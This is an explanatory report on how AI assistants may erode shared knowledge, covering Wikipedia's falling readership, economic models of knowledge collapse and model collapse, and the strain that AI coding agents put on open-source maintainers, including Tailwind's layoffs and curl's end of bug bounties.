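Wikipedia's overall readership is falling, though it is hard to say how fast. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in 2025 that human traffic was 8% lower than a year earlier. According to Gulf News' *From clicks to chat*, the decline became visible only after the Foundation tightened its rules for recognizing automated visits. An apparent surge of readers from Brazil had turned out to be mostly bots. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* gives a fall of 22.7% between March 2022 and March 2025, but it relies on estimates from Similarweb, an outside analytics company. Of the 50 information sites the report examined, 36 lost traffic over those three years, so the decline is not limited to Wikipedia.

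The Foundation's Marshall Miller, quoted in The Independent, believes that the decline reflects "the impact of generative AI and social media on how people seek information". None of these totals separates the effect of AI from that of social media, so the 8% may include readers who now watch a short video about a subject instead of searching for it. The English-German comparison roughly isolates the effect of the overviews, but only for search visits in 2024.

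Longer-term figures suggest that Wikipedia's traffic was already declining when AI arrived. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, an essay in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper *The Signpost*, reports that annual page views across Wikimedia's sites fell 9% between 2016 and 2025, from 194 billion to 177 billion, while the number of internet users grew by 83%. Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, doubts that AI summaries are the main reason. The essay says that younger people scroll through fragments instead of reading articles, and that Wikipedia had little in the languages of most people who have come online since 2016. Henner thinks AI has sped up the decline but did not cause it. The 8% fall in a single year, compared with 9% over nine years, is consistent with that view, although the two figures count somewhat different things.

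Registrations have fallen further than readership. New registrations on Wikimedia's sites dropped 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Henner puts the average decline at 5% a year. A steady fall at that rate would account for the whole drop, and about two thirds of the period had passed before ChatGPT came out. Registrations are therefore poor evidence that AI drives editors away, though AI may have sustained a decline that would otherwise have slowed.

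Over the same years the number of edits rose by 37%. Henner concludes that a shrinking group of committed volunteers is doing more of the work, and notes that there are now 2.1 times as many edits for each new registration. That ratio follows from the changes in edits and registrations (1.37 / 0.64 ≈ 2.1) and does not show how the edits are spread among established volunteers. Many people who register never become regular editors, so data on how many people edit every month and how long newcomers stay would show much more clearly whether the group is shrinking.

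In 2025, Lyu and colleagues looked for a direct effect of ChatGPT on Wikipedia. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's summary, recently created, popular articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers after its release than less similar articles did. The evidence that people also edited them less was weaker. This is what one would expect if assistants replace some visits immediately but affect editing later or only slightly. However, the results come from a limited set of articles, so they cannot show what happened to Wikipedia as a whole.

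There are good reasons to expect that Wikipedia will eventually lose editors if it loses readers. Henner describes a typical new editor as someone who reads an article, notices a mistake and clicks on "edit". Established editors also like to know that people read their work. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2011 study of Chinese Wikipedia by Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu, which found that when the authorities in mainland China blocked the site, editors elsewhere contributed less because they had lost much of their audience. But the block removed a large part of the readership and many fellow editors at once, so it is weak evidence of what losing 5% of search visits would do. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not estimate how that smaller loss would affect editing.

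Donations depend on visits too, because the Foundation raises most of its money through banners on the site. But revenue won't necessarily fall in proportion to traffic. If the readers who stop visiting only wanted to look up a date, they may have been the least likely to give, and those who still come for long articles may give as much as before. The Foundation can also show banners more often, though that would annoy some readers, or earn more from companies that pay for convenient access to its data. Falling page views therefore make a loss of income plausible, but they aren't enough to establish it.

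Losing visits reduces income more directly for publishers that depend on advertising. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that 100 million visits a month would be worth between $0.9 million and $3.1 million to a site with ordinary advertisements. Wikipedia carries no advertisements, which gives it some protection that most of the sites it cites lack. But a newspaper that closes for lack of income can no longer supply Wikipedia's editors with facts, so the overviews could harm Wikipedia even if its own readers kept visiting.

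### Crawlers and machine-written text

AI also adds to the work of running an encyclopedia. AI companies and search engines use programs called crawlers to copy web pages in bulk. Human readers mostly want popular articles, which a website can serve easily from stored copies. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which take the main servers more work to produce. Search engines have traditionally sent readers to the sites they copy, but AI companies send far fewer. Henner cites a measurement by the network company Cloudflare that Anthropic's crawlers fetched nearly 50,000 pages for every visitor the company sent back to a website, though this figure covers the web in general and not Wikimedia specifically. Crawlers that disguise themselves as people also make it harder to know how many readers are left, as the false surge from Brazil showed.

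Machine-written text makes more work for Wikipedia's volunteer editors. An assistant can draft a plausible article with footnotes in a minute, but a careful editor has to open each source to see whether it supports the sentence. A bad contribution can also mislead readers until somebody catches it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the pages cited in the overviews did not support 11% of the claims. At that rate, an article with 50 claims would contain five or six unsupported ones, and an editor would not know which without checking. Newcomers' drafts may have a higher or lower error rate than Google's summaries, and assistants can also help with the checking.

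Some volunteers object to AI text on principle. Henner acknowledged using Anthropic's Claude to help write and copyedit the essay on Wikipedia's future, and *The Signpost* published it with a notice advising readers who find this offensive not to read it.

### Have the articles become worse?

Henner writes that Wikipedia "has never been better", that it has more articles, and that more of them have earned "featured" status, which Wikipedians give to their best work. This is one experienced insider's judgment, but Henner was arguing that Wikipedia is in crisis and so had every reason to mention a decline in quality. That decline, the last step in the feared chain, has apparently not happened yet.

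Any decline in Wikipedia's quality might take years. An article about the French Revolution can stay good for a long time with little attention, and experienced editors can cover for missing newcomers until they retire or lose interest. Henner expects their departures to become harder and harder to make up for. The damage would probably appear first in articles that need frequent updating, such as those on living politicians or recent medicine, and in smaller language editions, which already have few editors. To test whether AI is responsible, researchers could compare articles on subjects where people now get complete answers from AI overviews with articles on subjects where they still click through. If it is, errors should start to last longer in the first group.

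For now, most readers have lost little. Wikipedia remains free and open to anyone who wants more than a summary, and Henner thinks its content probably reaches more people than ever through search engines and assistants. But people who read only the summary don't see the article's footnotes, its edit history or the discussions in which editors argued over a claim, and they can't correct a mistake.

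Whether this replacement is harmless depends on who would do the editors' work if they left. An AI system could in principle read newspapers and scientific journals and write its own encyclopedia, but it would still have to decide which source to trust when two conflict. Wikipedia's volunteers make these decisions in public, under rules that anyone can read and challenge. Overviews now use many of the results of their work at almost no cost to Google. If too few volunteers remained to keep the articles current, the overviews would get worse too, unless Google found another source or paid people to do the work.

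## Models of how private AI use can run down shared knowledge

Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions and Wikipedia has lost some of its visitors, but neither case yet shows that people know less as a result. Two mathematical models, both purely theoretical, show how that could happen. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes people who stop adding to shared knowledge because an assistant makes learning less worthwhile. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes an AI that gets worse the more people use it. In both models, sensible individual choices can leave everyone worse off under certain conditions, but nobody has yet measured whether those conditions hold.

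### Knowledge about one case and knowledge in general

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how dishwashers pump out water or how a disease develops. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as why a particular dishwasher has stopped. A good decision needs both. A doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat the patient without understanding the disease, so in the model, context-specific knowledge has no value by itself.

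People often gain context-specific and general knowledge at once. Someone who takes a dishwasher apart finds the fault and also learns something about pumps, which they can share with other owners on a forum. But the owner only wants clean dishes so, as with a forum post, they ignore the benefit to strangers when deciding how much effort to make. The assistant in the basic model replaces only the context-specific part. It can tell the owner to clean the filter, but it adds nothing to what people know about dishwashers in general.

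In the simplest version, each person makes one guess about the general facts and another about their own case, and succeeds only if both are close enough to the truth. The precision of a guess is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a higher number means a more reliable guess. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, which everyone shares, and let P(X) be the chance that a guess of that precision is close enough. For a person's own case, the precision is p + e + A, where p is what the person knows anyway, e is effort and A is the assistant's advice. Effort costs e^α/α, where α is a number above 1 that determines how quickly extra effort becomes harder. With the model's other scale factors set to 1, each person chooses the effort that maximizes

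P(X) × P(p + e + A) − e^α/α.

At the best choice, a little more effort would gain exactly as much as it costs:

P(X) × P′(p + e + A) = e^(α − 1).

Here P′ is the increase in the chance of success from a little more precision. It shrinks as precision grows, so a better assistant lowers the left side and people make less effort. Greater general knowledge raises the left side and encourages effort, because finding out what is wrong with one machine is more useful to someone who understands machines.

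### How quickly shared knowledge wears away

General knowledge goes out of date as new products, diseases and laws appear. In the model it changes from one period to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + contribution) + drift.

X′ is the stock of general knowledge in the next period, the contribution is what everyone's effort adds to it, and drift measures how much the world has changed in the meantime. 1/X is the variance of the error in what people believe, so learning reduces that variance and changes in the world add to it.

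Suppose drift is 0.25. A stock of 2 then stays at 2 only if the contribution is 2 per period, because 1/(2 + 2) + 0.25 = 1/2. If the contribution falls to 1 and stays there, the stock drops to 1.71 in the next period, then to 1.62, and settles near 1.56.

| Constant contribution per period | Stock of general knowledge in the long run | Chance that a general guess is close enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 84% |
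| 1 | 1.56 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

Losing half the contributions does surprisingly little damage, partly because a smaller stock of knowledge needs less upkeep. The contribution needed to maintain a stock of X is 0.25X²/(1 − 0.25X), so when little knowledge is left, halving the stock cuts the upkeep to about a quarter. Knowledge therefore never disappears while people keep contributing at a constant rate, however low. It collapses only if contributions fall as knowledge falls, and fall faster than the upkeep does.

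### When the decline feeds on itself

Whether effort falls that fast depends on α. When general knowledge is scarce, P(X) is roughly proportional to the square root of X, so the effort condition makes effort proportional to X^(1/(2(α − 1))). Upkeep is proportional to X². Effort therefore falls faster than upkeep if 1/(2(α − 1)) is greater than 2, that is, if α is below 1.25. With α = 1.5, halving the stock halves effort but cuts upkeep to a quarter, so knowledge recovers. With α = 1.2, halving the stock cuts effort to about 18% of its earlier level, which is less than the 25% needed for upkeep, so the stock keeps shrinking.

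Equivalently, knowledge can collapse only if the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is above 4. This elasticity is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for a little more effort falls by 1%. A value above 4 is a strong response, since a 10% lower reward would reduce effort by more than a third. It also means that additional effort becomes only slightly more tiring as people work harder. At an elasticity of exactly 4, someone who already makes twice as much effort as another person finds the next bit only 19% more tiring.

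A simplified example shows the effect of a better assistant when effort is this elastic. Let α be 1.2, and suppose that people contribute 0.354 × X^2.5 when the stock of knowledge is X. The stock settles at 2 if it starts above a tipping point of 0.76, and dwindles to nothing if it starts below. If a better assistant lowers contributions by 5% at every level of knowledge, the stock settles at 1.75 instead, and the tipping point rises to 0.96. If it lowers them by 10%, contributions are always too small to maintain the stock, and knowledge dwindles from any starting point. Because the elasticity is 5, a fall of about 2% in the reward for effort would cause that 10% cut.

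Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the full model behaves the same way. If the elasticity is above 4, there is a threshold of accuracy beyond which an assistant makes collapse inevitable. Below the threshold, a community can keep plenty of knowledge or get stuck with none. Getting stuck is a coordination failure, like that of the forum whose members would return only if the others did. The start of a collapse could be hard to notice. In the example, one period after contributions fall by 10%, the stock has fallen only from 2 to 1.95.

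### Why more accurate advice can make people worse off

A very accurate assistant can do harm even if effort is too inelastic for this trap. The next table gives solutions to the model's equations for α = 2, where the elasticity is only 1. Drift is again 0.25, p is 0.5, and the whole community contributes 10 for each unit of effort by a typical person. Welfare is the chance that both guesses are close enough, minus the cost of effort.

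| Assistant's precision | General guess close enough | Guess about own case close enough | Both close enough | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | 86% | 62% | 53% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 72% | 89% | 64% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 57% | 97% | 55% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 42% | 99% | 42% | 0.42 |

At first the better advice outweighs the loss of general knowledge. But once the advice is right 97% of the time, it has little room to improve, while general knowledge keeps declining. With a precision of 6, people are worse off than they were without an assistant. Even then, no individual would gain by giving up the assistant, because one person's extra effort would not restore the knowledge the community has lost.

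Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, welfare always has a single peak of this kind. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the research center that published the paper, calls this peak a "sweet spot". The peak's position depends on the numbers chosen and can be zero, in which case any assistant does harm in the long run.

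Given this result, a regulator could respond by requiring assistants to give less precise advice. Adding random error with a precision of 3 to an assistant with a precision of 6 would reduce its precision to 2, because 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. In the table, that would raise welfare from 0.42 to 0.64. If knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first have to suspend the assistant until people had rebuilt the stock of knowledge, and then allow it back with a permanent limit on its accuracy. The MIT Stone Center describes this two-phase policy as generally necessary, but according to the paper, the suspension is unnecessary if enough knowledge remains.

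The case for a suspension also depends on how the paper measures welfare. Acemoglu and colleagues compare policies by their average result over an endless future, so losses during a finite suspension do not affect the comparison, although they would matter a great deal to a patient who needs advice this year.

The policy would also be hard to carry out. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), a detailed critique of the model, points out that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse. Governments would have to agree on what accuracy means, measure it and check that other countries were not cheating. Kallel and El Louadi think rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, would be easier to introduce.

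They see more promise in pooling what people learn, for example through public forums, open repositories and professional bodies. In the model, pooling always helps because the same effort produces more general knowledge, which makes learning more worthwhile and so encourages further effort. It also lowers the tipping point and raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable. If twice as many people pooled their knowledge in the example, an assistant with a precision of 4 would give a welfare of 0.63 instead of 0.55. A single country or profession can start pooling without a worldwide agreement.

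But the benefit grows slowly. In very large communities, each doubling of the pool raises the collapse threshold by the same amount. If assistants' precision rose steadily, the pool would have to keep doubling for the threshold to keep up.

### An AI that gets worse with use

In the basic model, the assistant stays accurate about individual cases no matter how little people learn. Baumann and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania drop that assumption. They start from model collapse, in which AI models that learn from the output of earlier models lose accuracy and variety. If AI produces more of the writing on the web, later models may learn from worse material.

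In their model, people work in pairs on a joint product, such as a report, and share its benefit equally. Each person can do the work, let AI do it or do nothing. Suppose one person's work is worth 4.5, or 2.25 to each partner, and the worker gives up 2 to do it. Without AI, working is worthwhile even if the partner does nothing, since 2.25 is more than 2. Everyone therefore works, and each person gets 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5.

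Using AI subtracts only 1.5 from a person's payoff. AI's work is worth as much as a person's at first, but its value falls to 4.5 − mx when a share x of people use AI, where m is the strength of model collapse. People gradually copy whichever choice gives the higher payoff.

| Strength of collapse (m) | Share of people using AI | Welfare per person | Change from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | +0.50 |
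| 0.4 | 100% | 2.60 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.375 | −0.125 |

Baumann and colleagues call collapse weak if everyone ends up using AI, which in this example means m is below 1. Weak collapse can still be harmful. Everyone saves 0.5 in costs, so welfare falls if a person's work is worth over 0.5 more than the AI's.

When collapse is strong, some people go back to doing the work themselves. Let d be the cost that AI saves, here 0.5. A person who uses AI saves d but bears only half the drop in quality, mx/2, because the partner bears the other half. People stop switching when d = mx/2, so the share who use AI is x = 2d/m. At that point each AI user saves d and lowers the value of the product by 2d, a net loss of d for the pair. Multiplying this by the share who use AI gives an average loss per person of

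d × 2d/m = 2(human cost − AI cost)²/m.

With m = 2, this is 2 × 0.25/2 = 0.25. The loss gets smaller as collapse gets stronger, because more people go back to doing their own work. It is largest when the AI deteriorates just slowly enough for everyone to keep using it.

The formula also shows that model collapse alone does not explain the loss. If people bore the full drop in the quality of their own work, they would stop switching once that drop equaled the cost saved, and welfare would return to 2.5. Welfare falls below 2.5 because someone else bears half the damage. The result is therefore most relevant to shared work, such as a joint report, and less relevant to a letter whose quality matters only to the sender.

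Baumann and colleagues prove that welfare falls whenever people settle into a stable mixture of human work and AI use, even if quality does not decline in a straight line. They conclude that for any job worth keeping partly human, "society would be better off without genAI at all." In the model, that is true if the only alternative is unrestricted use. But their formula for the best share of users gives 12.5% when m = 2, with welfare of about 2.53, slightly higher than with no AI. A mixture of human and AI work in real life also does not prove that AI is doing harm, because people in the model are all alike and do the same task, while real people may use AI for what it does well and do the rest themselves.

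AI raises welfare on tasks that nobody would do without it, even when collapse is strong. If the work were worth only 3.5, nobody would do it without AI, and welfare would be zero. With AI, welfare would be 1.6 when m = 0.4 and 0.375 when m = 2.

### When a habit carries over

People might gain AI's benefits and avoid its harms by using it only for such neglected chores, but Baumann and colleagues worry that habit will prevent this. They model people who divide their time between "busy-work", such as transcribing recordings, where AI helps, and "poetry", their name for creative or scientific work where it does harm. The table shows the results for the parameter values they chose when people spend half their time on each.

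| | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose separately for each task | 1.00 | 1.34 | +0.34 |
| Habit makes them treat both tasks alike | 1.60 | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Habit turns the gain from AI into a loss, but more than half of this reversal comes from habit raising welfare without AI, from 1.00 to 1.60. Without AI, people who are used to working hard on poetry also do the busy-work they would otherwise neglect. Real people may not be so diligent about busy-work. The fall in welfare with AI, from 1.34 to 0.95, is more worrying. Weaker habits have a similar but smaller effect, and AI makes people better off even with the strongest habit if they spend more than about five eighths of their time on busy-work.

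Some evidence suggests that using AI affects how people approach the next task. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. These results show a short-term effect on persistence, but not whether people who still have access would use AI for work they used to prefer doing themselves.

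### Does AI really get worse as people use it?

Model collapse is easy to produce in an experiment. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes five generations of models that wrote medical reports. Each model after the first was trained only on the previous model's reports, and the reports came to cover a narrower range of diseases. In practice, developers can greatly reduce this effect by keeping the older human data and adding to it.

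Suppose each model estimates an average from 100 numbers, then generates 100 new numbers around that estimate for the next model. If each model uses only the latest batch, the errors add up, and after ten generations their variance is ten times as large as after one. If each model uses all the batches so far, each new batch has less influence than the one before, and the variance never exceeds about 1.65 times its first value. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that the error of real AI models also kept growing when new data replaced the old, and leveled off when the data accumulated.

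Other research is less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing AI-generated data with human data generally keeps harming models unless the AI-generated share shrinks toward zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of human data shrinks toward zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which they collapse very quickly. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the papers define collapse differently. A model can remain worse than one trained only on human data without getting worse in every generation. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) adds that enough human data prevents collapse, but more is needed than earlier work implied.

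None of this research measures m, the drop in AI's performance as more people use it. Developers can also choose what their models learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that about four fifths of the increase in web pages with AI-written or AI-edited text came from sites on the edges of the web, while the best-connected sites were the least likely to contain it. A developer who favors the best-connected sites can avoid much of the AI text, at least for now. Baumann and colleagues recommend labeling AI-generated material and tracking where data comes from, which would make such choices easier. They also think experiments probably understate the danger, because small early losses may build up.

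### Would people stop learning?

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, collapse depends most on the elasticity of effort. Kallel and El Louadi stress that the paper does not measure this elasticity, which probably differs widely between fields. Doctors and engineers have licenses, reputations and legal duties to protect, so they are unlikely to stop learning because an assistant answers well. A hobbyist who only wants a working dishwasher has none of these reasons to keep learning. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training makes effort less elastic.

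Measuring the elasticity would be difficult. Kallel and El Louadi propose studying workplaces that introduce assistants at different times and counting what people still contribute to shared documents and repositories. But they define elasticity as how much effort falls as the assistant becomes more accurate, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to how much effort falls as the reward for it falls. To convert one into the other, researchers would also need to know how much the assistant had reduced that reward.

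The threshold also depends on the equations. In a simpler version that Kallel and El Louadi use for illustration, a fixed percentage of general knowledge goes out of date each period, so halving the stock halves the upkeep instead of cutting it to a quarter. If the rest of the model stayed the same, an elasticity above 2 would be enough for collapse. Therefore, 4 is not a reliable threshold for real communities, even if someone could measure their elasticity.

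On the other hand, a few committed people can prevent a complete collapse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes people in each generation are identical and want the same things, and that generations don't overlap. Real communities include enthusiasts, teachers and retired experts who share what they know regardless of what an assistant can do. If such people kept up a twentieth of the original contribution of 2, the stock of knowledge would never settle below 0.58. That would be a serious loss, but new learners would still have something to build on.

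The decline of Stack Overflow shows that people post less in public, but not that they learn less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that, besides moving their questions to private channels, people may spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to follow the same people across public and private channels and see whether they contribute less, contribute elsewhere or stop altogether.

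Kallel and El Louadi also recall that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared that writing would make people forgetful. Similar fears about printing and calculators mostly proved wrong, partly because people developed new skills that earlier critics could not have taken into account. Judging an assistant's answers may become such a skill, and a model with fixed types of knowledge leaves it out. But Kallel and El Louadi see an important difference from the older tools, because writing stores the results of thinking, whereas an assistant can do some of the thinking itself.

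### AI that adds to general knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi's strongest objection is that AI also produces general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicted protein structures all biologists could build on. An assistant can also help a programmer turn a private fix into public documentation, so that programmers can contribute more with less effort.

Mathematical results from 2026 strengthen this point. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz judged the proof to contain a completely new construction. A computer can also check the proof. It gives everyone something new to build on, and an assistant that only passed on existing knowledge could not have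 produced it.

Kallel and El Louadi write as though the model had no room for such contributions, but Acemoglu and colleagues include them in an extension to AI-generated data. They add a constant amount s, which the AI discovers without human help:

1/X′ = 1/(X + human contribution + s) + drift.

General knowledge can then no longer vanish. With drift at 0.25 and s = 1, it would settle near 1.56 even if people contributed nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that a milder problem remains. As long as AI cannot fully replace human learning, a more accurate assistant still discourages effort and leaves less general knowledge.

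This reply holds s constant while the assistant improves, but in practice the same advances may improve both its advice and its discoveries. Suppose a better AI reduces the human contribution from 2 to 1. If the AI contributes 1 itself, the stock stays at 2, and if it contributes 2, the stock rises to about 2.27. In a second extension, AI also gets better at pooling what people learn. Acemoglu and colleagues show that general knowledge still dwindles as assistants become extremely accurate, but only if pooling does not improve too quickly. Whether better AI adds to general knowledge or reduces it therefore depends on whether its discoveries and improved pooling outweigh the drop in human contributions.

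The answer probably depends on how easily AI can check its own work. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to make real discoveries in games and formal proofs, where a computer can check whether a result is right. Programming is partly like this, since an agent can run its code and see whether it works. That may help explain why assistants became much better at programming while posting on Stack Overflow fell sharply. Kallel and El Louadi regard an eventual decline in the quality of AI advice as the model's most distinctive prediction, but in programming the advice has improved so far. AI developers may still have been drawing on old posts, open code, paid experts and their users' conversations, so the improvement doesn't prove that public contributions are unnecessary.

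An assistant cannot calculate how next year's dishwashers will fail or what side effects a new drug has. Someone has to observe these things and report them. The risk in the model applies most strongly to subjects like these, especially where no employer, regulator or manufacturer collects the reports and the public record depends on people who happen to share what they find.

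## Open-source software and AI coding agents

Open-source software comes with source code that anyone may read, change and reuse for free. Programmers publish much of it as packages, which are ready-made parts for other programs. The Financial Times app depends on more than 2,000 of them, according to Learner's July 2026 magazine article *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*. One of the most widely used is curl, which moves data across the internet and runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, is the only person who works on it full time. The other contributors are volunteers who come and go.

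Packages need constant upkeep because the devices and programs around them keep changing. Maintainers often get no money from users, but they benefit from them in other ways. Users read a package's documentation, ask questions and report faults. A few later fix faults themselves, and some become maintainers. A popular package also gives its author a reputation, which can lead to clients or a job. Learner, who programs as well as writes, traces the newspaper job to a free program that shows where rivers flow.

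In what programmers call vibe coding, a person describes a program in plain language, and an AI coding agent picks, installs and connects the open-source packages. The person may never learn the packages' names. Each package gets another download, but its maintainers get no visit, question or bug report from that person.

### Why supply could fall while use rises

In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), which Learner discusses, the economist Miklós Koren of Central European University and three colleagues model this problem. Developers in the model learn how good a package is only after writing it, and then publish it if the reward from its users covers the cost of publishing. Suppose publishing costs 100 and each user brings a reward of 1. A package with 150 users is worth publishing. If 70% of them start using it through an agent and bring no reward, the package earns only 45, and the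 developer keeps it private.

The model also includes benefits from AI, which makes packages easier to use and, because developers build new packages out of old ones, makes new software cheaper to write. If only professional developers use AI, everyone else still visits projects directly, so rewards stay the same while costs fall. Once other users switch too, rewards fall much further than costs. The table shows the results of the model's formulas, with the values Koren's group prefers, when 70% of use goes through AI.

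| | Only developers use AI | Other users switch too |
|---|---|---|
| Packages written | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | +5% | −5% |
| Welfare of users | +5% | −36% |

In the second case, AI makes any given package about 49% more valuable to users, but the smaller choice of packages cuts that value by 55% and the lower quality cuts it by another 5%. Multiplying 1.49 by 0.45 and 0.95 gives 0.64, a loss of 36%. More generally, if v is the share of use that goes through AI, welfare changes by a factor of

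(1 − v)^(1.125 × (1/σ − 1/θ)).

Here σ measures how readily users swap one package for another, and θ measures how readily they switch from direct use to AI. Koren's group sets σ at 1.5 and θ at 3. Welfare falls whenever θ is larger than σ.

Both values are uncertain. The figure for σ comes from a study of video games, and the figure for θ comes from experiments, published between 2023 and 2025, in which AI made programmers 26% to 56% more productive. If θ were only 1.5, AI would make packages about 2.2 times as valuable at the same level of use, and the loss of welfare would disappear. Agents have improved enough since those experiments to make a θ of 1.5 plausible. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) estimates that the length of programming tasks that the best agents complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. But a lower θ would not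 prevent the fall in published packages, which depends only on how many users stop bringing a reward.

Koren's group also calculated how much AI users would have to contribute to keep developers writing as many packages as before. At 70% AI use, cheaper development makes up for a drop of only about 11% in the average reward per user, so AI users would have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users. If they brought in nothing, about 84% of the reward would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company budgets.

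Some open-source projects may already depend little on attracting visitors. The 2024 Open Source Software Funding Survey estimated that organizations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly in their employees' working time. A large project whose maintainers work for technology companies has little to lose from fewer visitors. The risk is greater for someone who publishes a small package alone and hopes that people will notice it. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* raises the worry that if such people give up, nobody will produce the next Linux, the free operating system that began as a student's hobby.

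The researchers also ran experiments with six coding models. Learner reports that the packages these models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the kind of engagement that usually sustains maintainers. This supports the model's assumption that a package's use can grow without matching engagement, but it doesn't show that maintainers respond by giving up.

### Tailwind's lost customers

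Tailwind CSS is a free package for designing web pages, downloaded roughly 75 million times a month according to Starry Hope's *Tailwind Layoffs Hit 75% of Team as AI Kills Revenue*. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, makes its money from ready-made page components, which programmers discover while reading the documentation. On January 6, 2026, it laid off three of its four engineers, according to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue*. Chief executive Adam Wathan, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that Tailwind was growing faster than ever, but that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%.

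Wathan disclosed this while turning down a volunteer's proposal to make the documentation easier for AI models to read. The change would have helped people who use Tailwind through an agent, but might have given them even less reason to visit the site.

Lost visits cannot explain the whole fall in revenue. If average spending per visitor had stayed the same, a 40% drop in traffic would have cut revenue by 40%. For revenue to fall by 80%, the remaining visitors must have spent only a third as much on average. One likely reason, given in TBPN Digest's *Tailwind CSS lays off team* (2026), is that agents can now generate the kind of components the company sells. *Tailwind's AI Crisis*, a blog post by the software firm Leanware, reports that Tailwind Labs also sold these components under lifetime licenses. Sales may therefore have been bound to slow once most interested programmers had bought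 a license. Wathan blames AI, but the figures don't show how much each cause contributed, and the declines in traffic and revenue may not cover the same period.

Tailwind's layoffs left three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning*. TBPN Digest reported that the founder was open to selling the company. Most users have gained so far, since they still have the free package and can get components without paying. They would lose later if such a small team could not keep up with browser changes.

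### Contributions that take longer to review than to write

Anyone can propose a change to most open-source projects by sending a pull request, which a maintainer reads and accepts or rejects. Suppose a change used to take five hours to write and half an hour to review. An agent may cut the writing to five minutes, but somebody still has to do the review. Saffron (2025), a maintainer of the forum software Discourse, makes this complaint in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, told Learner that AI models also tend to alter parts of a file unrelated to the problem, which makes reviews more tedious. But he had seen worthless contributions long before AI, including from people who ran a spellchecker over the documentation and sent in the result.

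Maintainers used to have a good reason to be patient with beginners, because some gradually learned how the project worked and later helped run it. Steve Ruiz, who created the digital whiteboard tldraw, no longer sees much point in outside contributions if writing code is the easy part. People who only operate an agent may learn little about the project, and Ruiz can operate an agent without their help. In January 2026, Ruiz closed the project to all outside contributors. InfoQ (2026) reported that maintainers were closing their doors "at an alarming rate", and that the terminal program Ghostty had banned AI-generated code.

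Bans are much rarer than such cases suggest. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245. Adding the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations brought the total to 281. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. About two thirds required a person to review, understand or test the code, and nearly half required contributors to disclose that they had used AI. In an earlier, smaller sample, 78% of policies permitted or encouraged AI, so there is no sign of a shift toward bans.

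A project that allows AI can still be hard for a newcomer to join. The most common defenses in these policies were closing poor pull requests quickly, banning the people who sent them and refusing work from fully autonomous agents. Some projects also limited new or outside contributors. GitHub introduced policies and features against low-quality AI code, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Vibe-Coded AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code* (2026).

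### Curl gets too many good reports

Curl used to pay outsiders who found security flaws. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and Stenberg ended the payments on February 1, 2026. By April the false reports had stopped being a problem, according to a post by Stenberg that API Evangelist (2026) reproduces in part. Ending the payments gave people less reason to send false reports, but AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws, so it is unclear how much the new policy achieved by itself.

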